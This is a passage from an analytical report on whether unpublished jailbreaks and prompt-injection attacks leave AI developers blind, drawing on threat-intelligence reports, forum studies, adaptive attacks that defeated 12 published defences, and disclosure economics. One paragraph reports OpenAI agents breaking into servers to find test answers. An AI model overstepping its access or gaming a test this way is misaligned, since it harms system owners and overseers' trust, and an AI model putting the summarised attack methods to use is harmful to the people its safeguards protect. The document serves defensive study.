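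In February, Google (2026) reported that private companies around the world were also making frequent attempts to extract its models. It had seen no direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threats (well-resourced hacking groups, often working for states). In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the leading models and were targeting the surrounding software instead. For example, a group called TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting applications to models, and planted code that stole passwords and keys. Anthropic likewise writes that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. Both companies benefit from describing their models as hard to break, but they also benefit from making the threat look serious, and they could easily have presented some of these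 cases as more ingenious than they were.

Much of what the attackers knew came from published work. Google saw hackers experimenting with a file that gives a model lessons from more than 85,000 vulnerabilities, collected between 2010 and 2016 by WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform. The ShinyHunters attacker who claimed the bounties also appeared to collect other people's bounty reports to learn about particular targets. These reports concern weaknesses in ordinary software, not in AI models.

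### Whether the forum findings are out of date

When the first version of the CrimeBB study appeared in March 2026, with data through December 2025, Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. There are now several. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal developed with AI, which bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for administering computers. Google inferred the AI's role from the code, which had the tidy textbook style of a language model and included a made-up severity score. It warned the tool's maker before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack.

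In a more productive operation described by Anthropic, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, had Claude work around the clock on security products. Claude took the software apart, guessed where weaknesses might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code on copies in the group's own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group kept the working exploits in a private collection. The French-speaking hacker also used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. These cases are consistent with Anthropic's remark about novelty, because a vulnerability can be new to the software's maker but of a familiar type. They show that people are using AI to stockpile unpublished exploits. The known examples so far are for ordinary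 software, and nobody has documented a comparable private stock of jailbreaks.

Hughes and colleagues have since extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. From January, forum users took up Claude in large numbers, mostly for routine programming. Jailbreaks were still in demand but had become more elaborate, and one user recommended a procedure that needed models from two different companies. The researchers think this is because the developers' countermeasures are fairly successful. The guide that Trim posted in March suggests that simpler methods were still circulating, if its claims were true. Newcomers kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of the models without expertise, and many people who finished a project couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues still conclude that AI had not seriously disrupted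 the hacking side of the underground by mid-2026.

Anthropic, looking at the same months, concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is the French-speaking hacker, who worked alone and got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations. Anthropic and the forum study can both be right, because they describe different people. The forums are full of beginners and small-time fraudsters, while Anthropic picked out the most striking operations it had found. How much skill the hacker had to begin with is also hard to judge from outside. The forum study is now out of date on what AI can do for a determined attacker. Its findings about how criminals get past safeguards have held up better, since neither company reports anything cleverer than what the forums were already discussing.

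### Phishing pages and the research that missed them

The gap between what researchers study and what attackers do predates chatbots. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% of the papers tested only neural networks, although many working systems rely on simpler kinds of machine learning. Image data appeared in 63%, while only 5% looked at malware, phishing or network intrusion, which security companies deal with every day. While 80% used standard research benchmarks, only 20% tested a real deployed system. More than a quarter never mentioned what an attack or a defence would cost.

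The team then looked for adversarial examples in real attacks. A database of more than 1,600 AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", so they turned to a security company whose product detects phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a real company's login page to steal passwords. The product compares a page's appearance with that of the real site, and passes the page to a human analyst when it can't classify it. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and couldn't classify 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most popular targets.

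Two of the researchers reviewed these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped at 100 candidates, after 4,600 pages. Only about 2% of the pages, then, looked as if they might have been deliberate evasion. The product had trouble with the rest for more ordinary reasons, such as a logo that was new to it.

Phishers used simple tricks on the 100 candidate pages, often more than one to a page. On 25 pages the phisher changed how the company's name was written in the logo, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 the phisher cropped it. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo at all. On others, the phisher stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or misspelled words like "password". Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. Nothing suggested that anyone had calculated the best change to each pixel, as attackers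 do in research papers, although Apruzzese and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to prove how somebody made a given image.

A more serious problem with this evidence is that the researchers saw only the pages that the product classified with low confidence. The product would have classified a really good adversarial example as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would have looked at it. The sample therefore contains attacks that partly worked and would omit those made with a better method.

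A contest that the team also studied suggests that such an attacker could exist. Contestants were given ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that it got past all seven detectors but looked the same to a visitor. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages. The winners had planned to develop their attack on copies of the detectors, but instead relied on their knowledge of how web pages work and needed only 320 queries. One person working alone finished in 12 days. The contest was easier than a real attack because contestants could see how suspicious the detectors rated each page, which real phishers usually can't. Two of the top four teams published their methods afterwards, which a criminal with the same skills would have had no reason to do.

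### Few secrets or few witnesses

Perhaps attackers have few secrets because they don't need any. Konstantin Berlin, who leads AI work at the security company Sophos, argued this in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples when so many ordinary attacks already get past detection. The way people responded to being blocked also fits this explanation. They rephrased requests that Claude refused, and opened another account or stole a key when they were banned. Even the group that attacked thirty companies to get an unreleased model had no secret method that worked.

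Alternatively, the evidence may cover only careless or talkative attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Someone who can disguise a request well enough to fool the safeguards may well fool the automated monitoring too, since both have to recognize harmful content. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says investigators also draw on outside partners and public information. But the company learned of the radio operation in the Central African Republic, which produced material daily, through a tip from an investigative group. Without that tip, the operation might have gone on for much longer.

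Forum talk has a similar weakness, which grows as safeguards improve. Fraudsters have more reason to keep a jailbreak secret now that a shared one may last only days. Good jailbreaks have been scarce on the forums since late 2024, which could mean that developers have made them rare or that the people who have them have stopped sharing.

For everyday crime, the first reading is better supported. Forum posts, company records and intercepted phishing pages come from different places and years, and all of them show people using cheap, familiar methods. This agreement is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers who keep to themselves, because all three sources tend to miss them. Such attackers don't post on open forums, try not to trigger a company's alarms, and would want a detector to rate their attacks as harmless with high confidence. We therefore can't use these sources to estimate even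 roughly how many such attackers there are.

The two readings also conflict less than they seem to, because a crude method can still be unpublished. A fraudster who found one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's combinations of public techniques would have nothing new to teach a researcher, but the developer still wouldn't know that the combination worked. Evidence that attackers lack original ideas is therefore only weak evidence that they have no unpublished attacks.

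State attackers are the hardest to assess, because most of what is publicly known about their methods comes from cases where an American company noticed them using its model. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it, and Google has watched a North Korean group send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities. Both efforts were persistent and well organized, but nothing in either account suggests a secret way past the model's safeguards. The agencies may not have one, or they may avoid using it where it could be detected. An agency would risk losing such a method each time it used it on a service whose owner keeps records, and for much of its work it could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outside company would see the activity.

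## The argument that unpublished attacks leave defenders blind

People who favour publication often argue that nobody can defend a system against an attack they have never seen. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers build and test their defences against attacks they know.
2. Attackers hold attacks that the defenders do not know.
3. Defences against known attacks do not stop the unknown ones.
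4. Defenders will not learn of the unknown ones in time by some other route.

If all four premises are true, a developer can pass every test it knows how to run while strangers get past its safeguards. If any one is false, the argument fails. Not knowing about an attack does no harm if the safeguards happen to stop it, and the developer isn't unaware for long if it finds the attack in its own logs the next day. How far each premise holds also depends on the system and the attacker.

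### Tests on a fixed list

The easiest way to test a new defence is to try a collection of prompts that broke earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and list Meta's Llama team and xAI among those who do it. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Some researchers also run an automated attack from an earlier paper, but they usually don't adapt it to the defence they are testing.

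Developers also use known attacks to build defences. Some train a model on these attacks so that it learns to resist them. Others train a separate filter on both harmless prompts and known malicious ones. The first premise therefore describes much of the published research well, but it is less true of large AI companies, which also pay testers to find new attacks.

A good score on a fixed list of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a developer tries 300 known jailbreaks and none works, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of future attacks would succeed, provided those attacks are a random draw from the same source as the list. (With no successes in *n* tests, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But attackers keep trying until something works and then use it again, so the limit doesn't apply to them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines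 the more basic question of when a success rate from this kind of testing can count as a measurement of a system's safety at all.

The premise also doesn't specify who must know about an attack for it to count as known. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites an interview study in which almost two-thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common types of attack the interviewers mentioned. Researchers had been publishing on these attacks for years. Defenders can therefore be unaware of published attacks too, and more publication would not necessarily help.

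### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well 12 recent defences, which work in different ways, hold up against attackers who study them first. Each of their automated attacks repeatedly proposes prompts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the scores to write better ones. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on the scores of the prompts it suggests. Another keeps the most promising prompts and has a language model vary them. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

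For each defence, the team picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. The table gives results for eight of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
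| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters inputs with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a separate detector | 71% |

Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The rows of the table are not comparable because the team followed each defence's own test procedure, but the gap between fixed and adapted attacks is so large that these differences hardly matter. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

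Keeping the design secret would have helped MELON, another of the 12 defences, but not very much. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action anyway, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text, so MELON raises an alarm. An attack that took no account of this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

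These percentages come from attacks with two advantages that a fraudster typing into a chatbot lacks. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and when attacking filters, they gave their search program the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a company may combine several, although they report that their attacks got past combinations of filters too. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, since filters block unsophisticated attacks, which most criminals seem to use.

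The experiment supports the third premise, because defences built around known attacks failed against other attacks. But it also weakens the argument for publication. Nasr and colleagues used no secret methods, and they write that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. The designers of the 12 defences missed these failures because their tests were weak, and they could have found most of the failures by reading the same literature and trying harder to break their own work. One more published jailbreak would have given them another attack to test against, but would probably have left the defences just as easy to break.

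A fix for one attack can still stop some others. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) measured this for ordinary software in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They had AI agents attack and repair programs, then looked at periods in which the original exploit no longer worked and nobody was changing the code. A different exploit worked in 92 of 524 such periods, or about 18%. In the rest, every other exploit the team had results for failed, though an untried one might have worked. The 18% is not the failure rate of finished repairs, because many of the periods came from the same sessions and some came when an agent was halfway through its work. Still, the third premise is too strong as it stands. Defences against known attacks can stop some unknown ones, but not reliably, and for language models the failures can be severe.

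### Counting what nobody has reported

In ordinary software, attackers know of vulnerabilities that defenders don't. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The records covered 2002 to 2016, and at the end of that period 38% of the exploits still relied on vulnerabilities that, as far as anyone could tell, no outsider had found. Nobody has obtained comparable records for attacks on AI systems, so any estimate of the unknown attacks has to start from the reported ones.

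One way to make such an estimate comes from wildlife biology. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs in a pond. Catch *n*₁ frogs, mark them and put them back. A week later, catch *n*₂ frogs and count the number *m* that have marks. If the marked frogs have mixed with the rest, their share of the second catch should be about the same as their share of the whole pond, *N*:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

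This is called capture-recapture. To apply it to flaws, two teams test the same system separately, and a flaw that both teams find counts as a marked frog. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain that neither has found. Geer recommends a slightly different formula, ((*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1)) − 1, which gives about 97.

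The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the system really has 300 flaws, of which 30 are easy to find and 270 are hard. The first team finds 22 easy flaws and 18 hard ones, and the second finds 15 of each. If the teams work independently, we should expect them to share 22 × 15 / 30 = 11 easy flaws and 18 × 15 / 270 = 1 hard one. The lists are again 40 and 30 flaws long with 12 in common, so the estimate is again 100, but 242 flaws remain unseen instead of 42. Under the formula, a large overlap implies that few flaws are left, but here the lists overlap so much because both teams found many of the easy flaws.

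An analyst could try to correct for this by estimating easy and hard flaws separately, an approach Geer mentions. But in the example, the estimate for hard flaws depends on a single shared finding. Two shared findings would have cut it from 270 to 135, and with none, there would have been no estimate. More teams would help. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* checked such estimates against data from actual inspections and found that none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low.

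Attackers who search differently cause a worse problem. If both teams write all their prompts in English, neither list will include a flaw that appears only in another language, so the estimate will miss it. The figure of 100 is at best an estimate of what people who work like these two teams could find. Geer points out that the most skilled finders of vulnerabilities don't talk about their work, so nobody can check how much their searches overlap with everyone else's. Differences between the two teams, on the other hand, make the estimate too high. If one team tests only images and the other only text, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will give an enormous total.

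The population should also stay the same between the two catches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate for a fixed body of code may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly, because they add new vulnerabilities. AI companies often update their models and filters, so two teams that test a chatbot a month apart may not be testing the same system.

It is unclear what counts as one jailbreak. If every rewording of a prompt is a separate attack, the number has no practical limit, and if all the prompts that one fix would block count as one attack, the number depends on the fix. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is in practice unlimited even for ordinary software. Part of his case is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure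 can take any program and decide whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never revealing a password. This rules out a universal method for listing everything that is wrong with a program. It does not show that every program has endless vulnerabilities, and programmers have proved some programs free of particular kinds.

The strength of the argument depends heavily on how plentiful vulnerabilities are. Geer takes up Schneier's question of whether they are dense or sparse. Fixing one vulnerability is real progress if a product has six, but changes almost nothing if it has six thousand. When attacks are plentiful, the second premise is almost certainly true, since attackers can easily find some that the developer hasn't, but the developer gains little from hearing about any one of them. When attacks are scarce, each report is valuable, but attackers are less likely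 to hold a secret stock. The case for publication is strongest when attackers have many secrets and each secret matters, and these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Both can hold if an attack reveals the cause of a family of others, because a single report then lets the developer block them all.

For jailbreaks, the evidence suggests a plentiful supply, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal ones in each of two leading models. Geer describes another test that developers could run on their own records. It estimates the number of frogs in the pond from two equally long hunts, with the frogs caught in the first hunt removed before the second. If the first hunt catches 78 and the second 57, and each catches the same fraction of the frogs present, then 78 / *N* = 57 / (*N* − 78), which gives *N* ≈ 290. If the second catch is as large as the first, the formula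 gives no answer, because the first hunt made no noticeable difference to the population. A developer who fixes every reported jailbreak and keeps receiving just as many new ones should likewise suspect that the supply is very large. However, the same pattern could appear if more people were looking for jailbreaks, so the developer would also need to know how hard people were looking.

### Whether someone else finds the same attack

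A defender may learn of a secret attack when someone else finds and reports it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the vulnerabilities in BUSBY's collection in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and about 40% over all 14 years.

At 5.7% a year, the chance that a secret is rediscovered within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. Another analysis in the same study produced a much higher figure. Ablon and Bogart followed 127 of the exploits from the date when BUSBY found the vulnerability and estimated that half would be public after 5.07 years. The figures differ at least partly because the 5.7% is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and the collection behind it included exploits whose status was uncertain or that a code change had disabled. The 127 included only exploits that were definitely still secret or definitely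 public. A fair reading is that between a quarter and a half of such secrets come out within five years.

Even the higher figure should not reassure defenders much. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. If the risk is constant, an exploit has about a 13% chance of becoming public in any one year. Commercial chatbots rarely stay in service for five years, so the one-year figure matters more for most of them.

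In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two people reported the same vulnerability. They examined 2,679 records, mostly of serious vulnerabilities, from four software projects. After a first version of the study, they removed many supposed duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. In the corrected data, 340 of the vulnerabilities, or 12.7%, had at least two independent finders. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5%, but that figure comes from 57 records, and the project did not record duplicates consistently.

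The 12.7% cannot be compared directly with RAND's 5.7%, because only RAND's figure is a yearly rate. People have little reason to report a vulnerability once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only for a short time after the first report. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. If nobody had fixed the vulnerabilities, more people would probably have found them. But these were all vulnerabilities that somebody chose to report, and they may be easier to find than the ones skilled attackers keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different vulnerabilities from public bug hunters and use different techniques, which would explain why the overlap was small.

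Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often secret vulnerabilities become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about foreign agencies that find the same vulnerabilities and also keep them secret. This is a good objection in the debate about stockpiles, but it matters less for the argument about blindness, because a foreign agency that keeps its discovery secret doesn't help the defender either. Lawfare's other concern, that RAND's collection is small and perhaps unusual, applies to both debates.

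Defenders could discover an attack sooner if it transfers between models. Suppose an attack works on four companies' models, and each company's testers have a 5.7% chance of finding it in a year. If the groups search independently, the chance that at least one finds it that year is 1 − 0.943⁴, or about 21%. The 5.7% figure comes from software and is only a stand-in for AI systems. The other three companies benefit only if the first one tells them, which current agreements with testers do not clearly allow. Transfer also helps attackers, who can use one attack against all four companies' models.

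AI-assisted search could change the rates more. If defenders and independent researchers could search ten times as fast, and nothing else changed, they would do ten years of searching in one, and the chance of rediscovery in a year would rise from 5.7% to about 44%. But attackers have the same tools. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face when they were only trying to find the answers to a test.

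Defenders also need to repair the vulnerabilities they find. Heldt and colleagues gave AI agents 209 publicly known vulnerabilities and details of the crash each one caused. An agent running GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. A third, running GPT-5.3-Codex, repaired slightly more than it exploited (175 against 161), though that difference could be chance. Faster discovery will help defenders less if they can't repair vulnerabilities equally fast.

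It is harder to predict whether AI will lead the two sides to find the same attacks. Ablon and Bogart note that researchers who use the same techniques can find many of the same vulnerabilities, even deeply hidden ones. If everyone searches with the same few leading models, they may well find the same attacks, which would then stay secret for less time. But if there are very many attacks to find, each side could find hundreds and have few in common with the other.

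Data on duplicate reports could settle this, but RAND's data end in 2016 and Herr and colleagues' in 2017, and both cover only ordinary software. AI companies that run bug bounties are best placed to supply newer figures, because they can see how often different people report the same jailbreak. A high share of duplicates would suggest that attacks don't stay secret for long. Until such figures are available, the software rates are a weak guide to jailbreaks.

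### Learning of an attack from its use

The people Ablon and Bogart interviewed said most of their exploits stopped working because the software changed, and a smaller number because somebody else found the vulnerability. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit had given it away. Customers seldom told them how or when they used an exploit, so they were not in a good position to know. Still, their answers suggest that attacks on ordinary software can go on for a long time without revealing the vulnerability.

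Using an attack reveals much more when the target model runs on its developer's own computers, because the attacker has to send the developer the complete text of the jailbreak. A developer that keeps its logs can search them later with a better detector and find attacks it missed. This is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise, at least for attackers who use the same method often. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run without the developer seeing their prompts.

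The developer still has to pick out the attack from other conversations. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them use an unpublished jailbreak. A monitor that flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest will produce about 100,900 alerts, of which 900 are real. Staff would have to read more than a hundred alerts for each attack they found. Looking for accounts with many alerts can help, but it works badly against someone who spreads requests over many accounts or needs only one answer.

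Developers receive incident reports when an attack does visible damage. The victim of a prompt injection may notice that an assistant has sent an email or deleted a file, and the text that caused it may still be in the mailbox. A jailbreak usually has no such victim. If someone uses one to get instructions for making a weapon, the first visible sign may come months later, and investigators may never connect it with a chatbot. Slowly copying a model by sending it queries may also do no damage that anyone would report. Developers therefore learn less from these reports about attacks by their customers than about attacks that hurt them.

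Whether the developer finds a jailbreak in time depends on the crime. If the developer finds it within a week, it loses most of its value to a fraudster who needs it every day, but a week is more than enough time for someone who needs only one dangerous answer. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for rare, serious misuse and for open-weight models, and weakest for routine crime on a monitored service.

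A defender can also disable an attack without learning of it. About 10% of the exploits in the RAND collection no longer worked on current versions because programmers had revised the code for other reasons. When an AI company retrains or replaces a model, it may similarly block jailbreaks it never knew about. It may also make new ones possible, and defenders would not know about either change.

### Protection against attacks nobody has described

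The most serious objection to this argument is that defenders can know about a weakness without knowing how attackers exploit it. A bank can tell that a window is easy to break without a list of every burglar's tools. Nasr and colleagues found the weaknesses in the 12 defences by asking what the best possible attacker would do, and they didn't need anyone to give them a secret jailbreak first. Computer security has long relied on a similar assumption, that the attacker already knows how the system is designed.

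Google similarly found and reduced a weakness in Gmail without waiting for a criminal to reveal it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a model that identifies the type of each attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they could make Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, and the file might then go to a scanner that wouldn't detect the malware. They developed a defence, and Google put it into service. Against the new version, an attacker with large resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

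Training can use the same idea. Instead of showing a model a fixed collection of attacks, the developer searches for the most damaging change to each example during training and teaches the model to resist that. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's parameters *θ* to solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ],

where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part looks for the worst change *δ* within the limit *ε*, and the outer part adjusts the model to make that worst case less bad. Nasr and colleagues say that among ways of training on attacks, only this kind has given image classifiers meaningful robustness. Its weakness is that the search for the worst change may miss it, so the developer still can't be sure that nobody will find a better attack.

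A certified defence removes that doubt by means of a proof. In a method called randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Moving the original input a little barely changes the set of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, then no change smaller than

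*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. In practice the system estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. Apart from that, it covers every attack within the limit, including those that nobody has published or even thought of. Within that limit, the third premise is false.

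But the limit is very tight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes all of them equally, an *R* of 0.64 allows a change of less than 0.002 to each value. The certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign or a cropped logo on a phishing page, because those changes are far larger. A similar limit would also give little protection against malware because, as the Gmail study points out, a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious if it runs.

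Such a proof is even harder to construct for language. Two prompts can ask for the same thing without sharing a word, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, so there is no obvious distance within which all prompts should get the same treatment. A proof would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer. Spring describes a similar limit for ordinary software. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, but the program may still do the wrong thing if the design was mistaken or someone uses it in a setting the designers never considered.

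Developers can get firmer guarantees by limiting what a model can do. If an email assistant has no way to send messages, no prompt injection can make it forward the mailbox. The developer can be confident of this without knowing any attacks. But an attacker may still be able to make the assistant give its user a false summary, and customers often want an assistant that can send email.

All these protections hold only within the defender's threat model, so the defender is most exposed to unpublished attacks that break one of its assumptions. Such an attack might, for instance, reach the AI model through a source of text that nobody thought an attacker could control. If the person who finds it doesn't disclose it, the developer will keep aiming worst-case tests at the wrong attacks. Withholding a new wording for a familiar trick does much less harm, because a developer who tests hard enough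 has a fair chance of finding it, or something close to it, without help.

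## Whether publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing an attack informs criminals as well as developers, so it makes people safer only if defenders get more use out of it than attackers do. People in computer security were debating when that happens long before chatbots existed, so most of the evidence concerns ordinary software, and not all of it applies to AI.

### The case for openness

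Supporters of openness often start with Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about military ciphers in 1883, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a leaked key in a day, but replacing a whole cipher takes much longer. The principle is good advice about defences, because a developer shouldn't rely on a filter's workings staying secret, but it has less to do with attacks. Someone can accept it and still think that a person who finds a way past the filter shouldn't publish the method.

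*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that applies more directly to attacks. Flaws in open-source software are hard to keep secret, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to improve the code, so openness helps programmers more than it helps hackers. By contrast, an army would gain very little from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. On this view, the value of publication depends on how much defenders can learn from outsiders.

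Openness also lets people learn from one another's mistakes. Ariel Waissbein made this point in a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Eric Rescorla, a security consultant who doubted that publishing vulnerabilities did much good. Waissbein thought the benefit came when the security community built a theory around its mistakes and found lasting solutions. Work in machine learning gives this some support, since Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences using ideas other researchers had already published. Publication also reaches people a private report would miss, such as other developers whose models have the same weakness and anyone running an open-weight model.

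The last common argument, from Schneier, is that vendors fix bugs because they fear publicity. Researchers can test this argument, unlike the others, against patch dates.

### Rescorla's case against routine disclosure

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a particular vulnerability. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a patch and an announcement together. Criminals read the announcement and attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is no harm unless a criminal finds the same vulnerability, which happens with probability *p*. In that case a small group exploits it privately, at a cost of *C*_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then announces a patch and *C*_pub follows anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces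 the expected harm only if

*p* (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that public exploitation causes 100 units of damage and private exploitation adds 25. The researcher should disclose only if a criminal has more than an 80% chance of finding the vulnerability. Rescorla expected private exploitation to be fairly small, because few attackers would know the secret and heavy use would reveal it.

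Rescorla used ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST, to estimate *p*. If finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply, people should find fewer in a given release of a program as it ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply is practically endless, a criminal will almost never find the same vulnerability as the researcher, and disclosure only causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

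He then tried assumptions that favoured disclosure. He pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities and ignored a known bias in the data, which gave a half-life of about two and a half years, and he assumed that criminals would eventually find every vulnerability. Even so, disclosure makes harm happen sooner, and people usually prefer it later. If they discount the future at 3% a year, private exploitation must add at least 12% to the total cost before disclosure is worthwhile. At 12% a year, it must add about 52%.

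Critics focused on *p*. Christopher Cramer (2004) argued on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla had set it too low, and Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Later measurements put rediscovery well above zero, though usually below the 80% that the made-up figures require. Rescorla himself concluded only that he had found no evidence of a benefit large enough to justify the effort, and he described his data as being in bad shape.

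Two of Rescorla's exceptions are important for AI. His argument covers routine publication of new examples of known kinds of vulnerability, and he thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. He also noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a vulnerability without revealing it. This was difficult in 2004 because criminals could examine a patch to see what it repaired. A company that runs its own chatbot can change a filter overnight without customers having to install a patch that criminals could also download. If the change works, announcing the attack afterwards does hardly any harm, and most of Rescorla's objection to disclosure no longer applies.

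### What happened to patches and attacks

There is some evidence that publicity speeds up patching. Vendors released patches sooner when vulnerabilities were disclosed early, and sooner still when CERT/CC disclosed them, according to an earlier study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang cited in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). But The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that plotted the earlier study's data, argued that a simple curve of how long vulnerabilities stayed unpatched goes against the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching. This is a reason for caution more than a refutation, because vulnerabilities that finders publish without warning may differ from those they report privately, which can make a simple curve misleading.

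Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* is less favourable to early publication. It examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited and found that when working exploit code came out before a patch, attackers had an average head start of 47 days. Publishing the code early did not make companies fix the problem faster, as Help Net Security also reported. The 47 days may not be typical, because the sample included only exploited vulnerabilities. The threat of publication may also prompt a vendor to act even if publication itself does not.

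Arora and colleagues used honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to see how attackers respond. Their network records came from 14 honeypots and covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared the traffic with known attack patterns for 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from ICAT. Each vulnerability was secret, published without a patch, or patched, and many changed status during the study.

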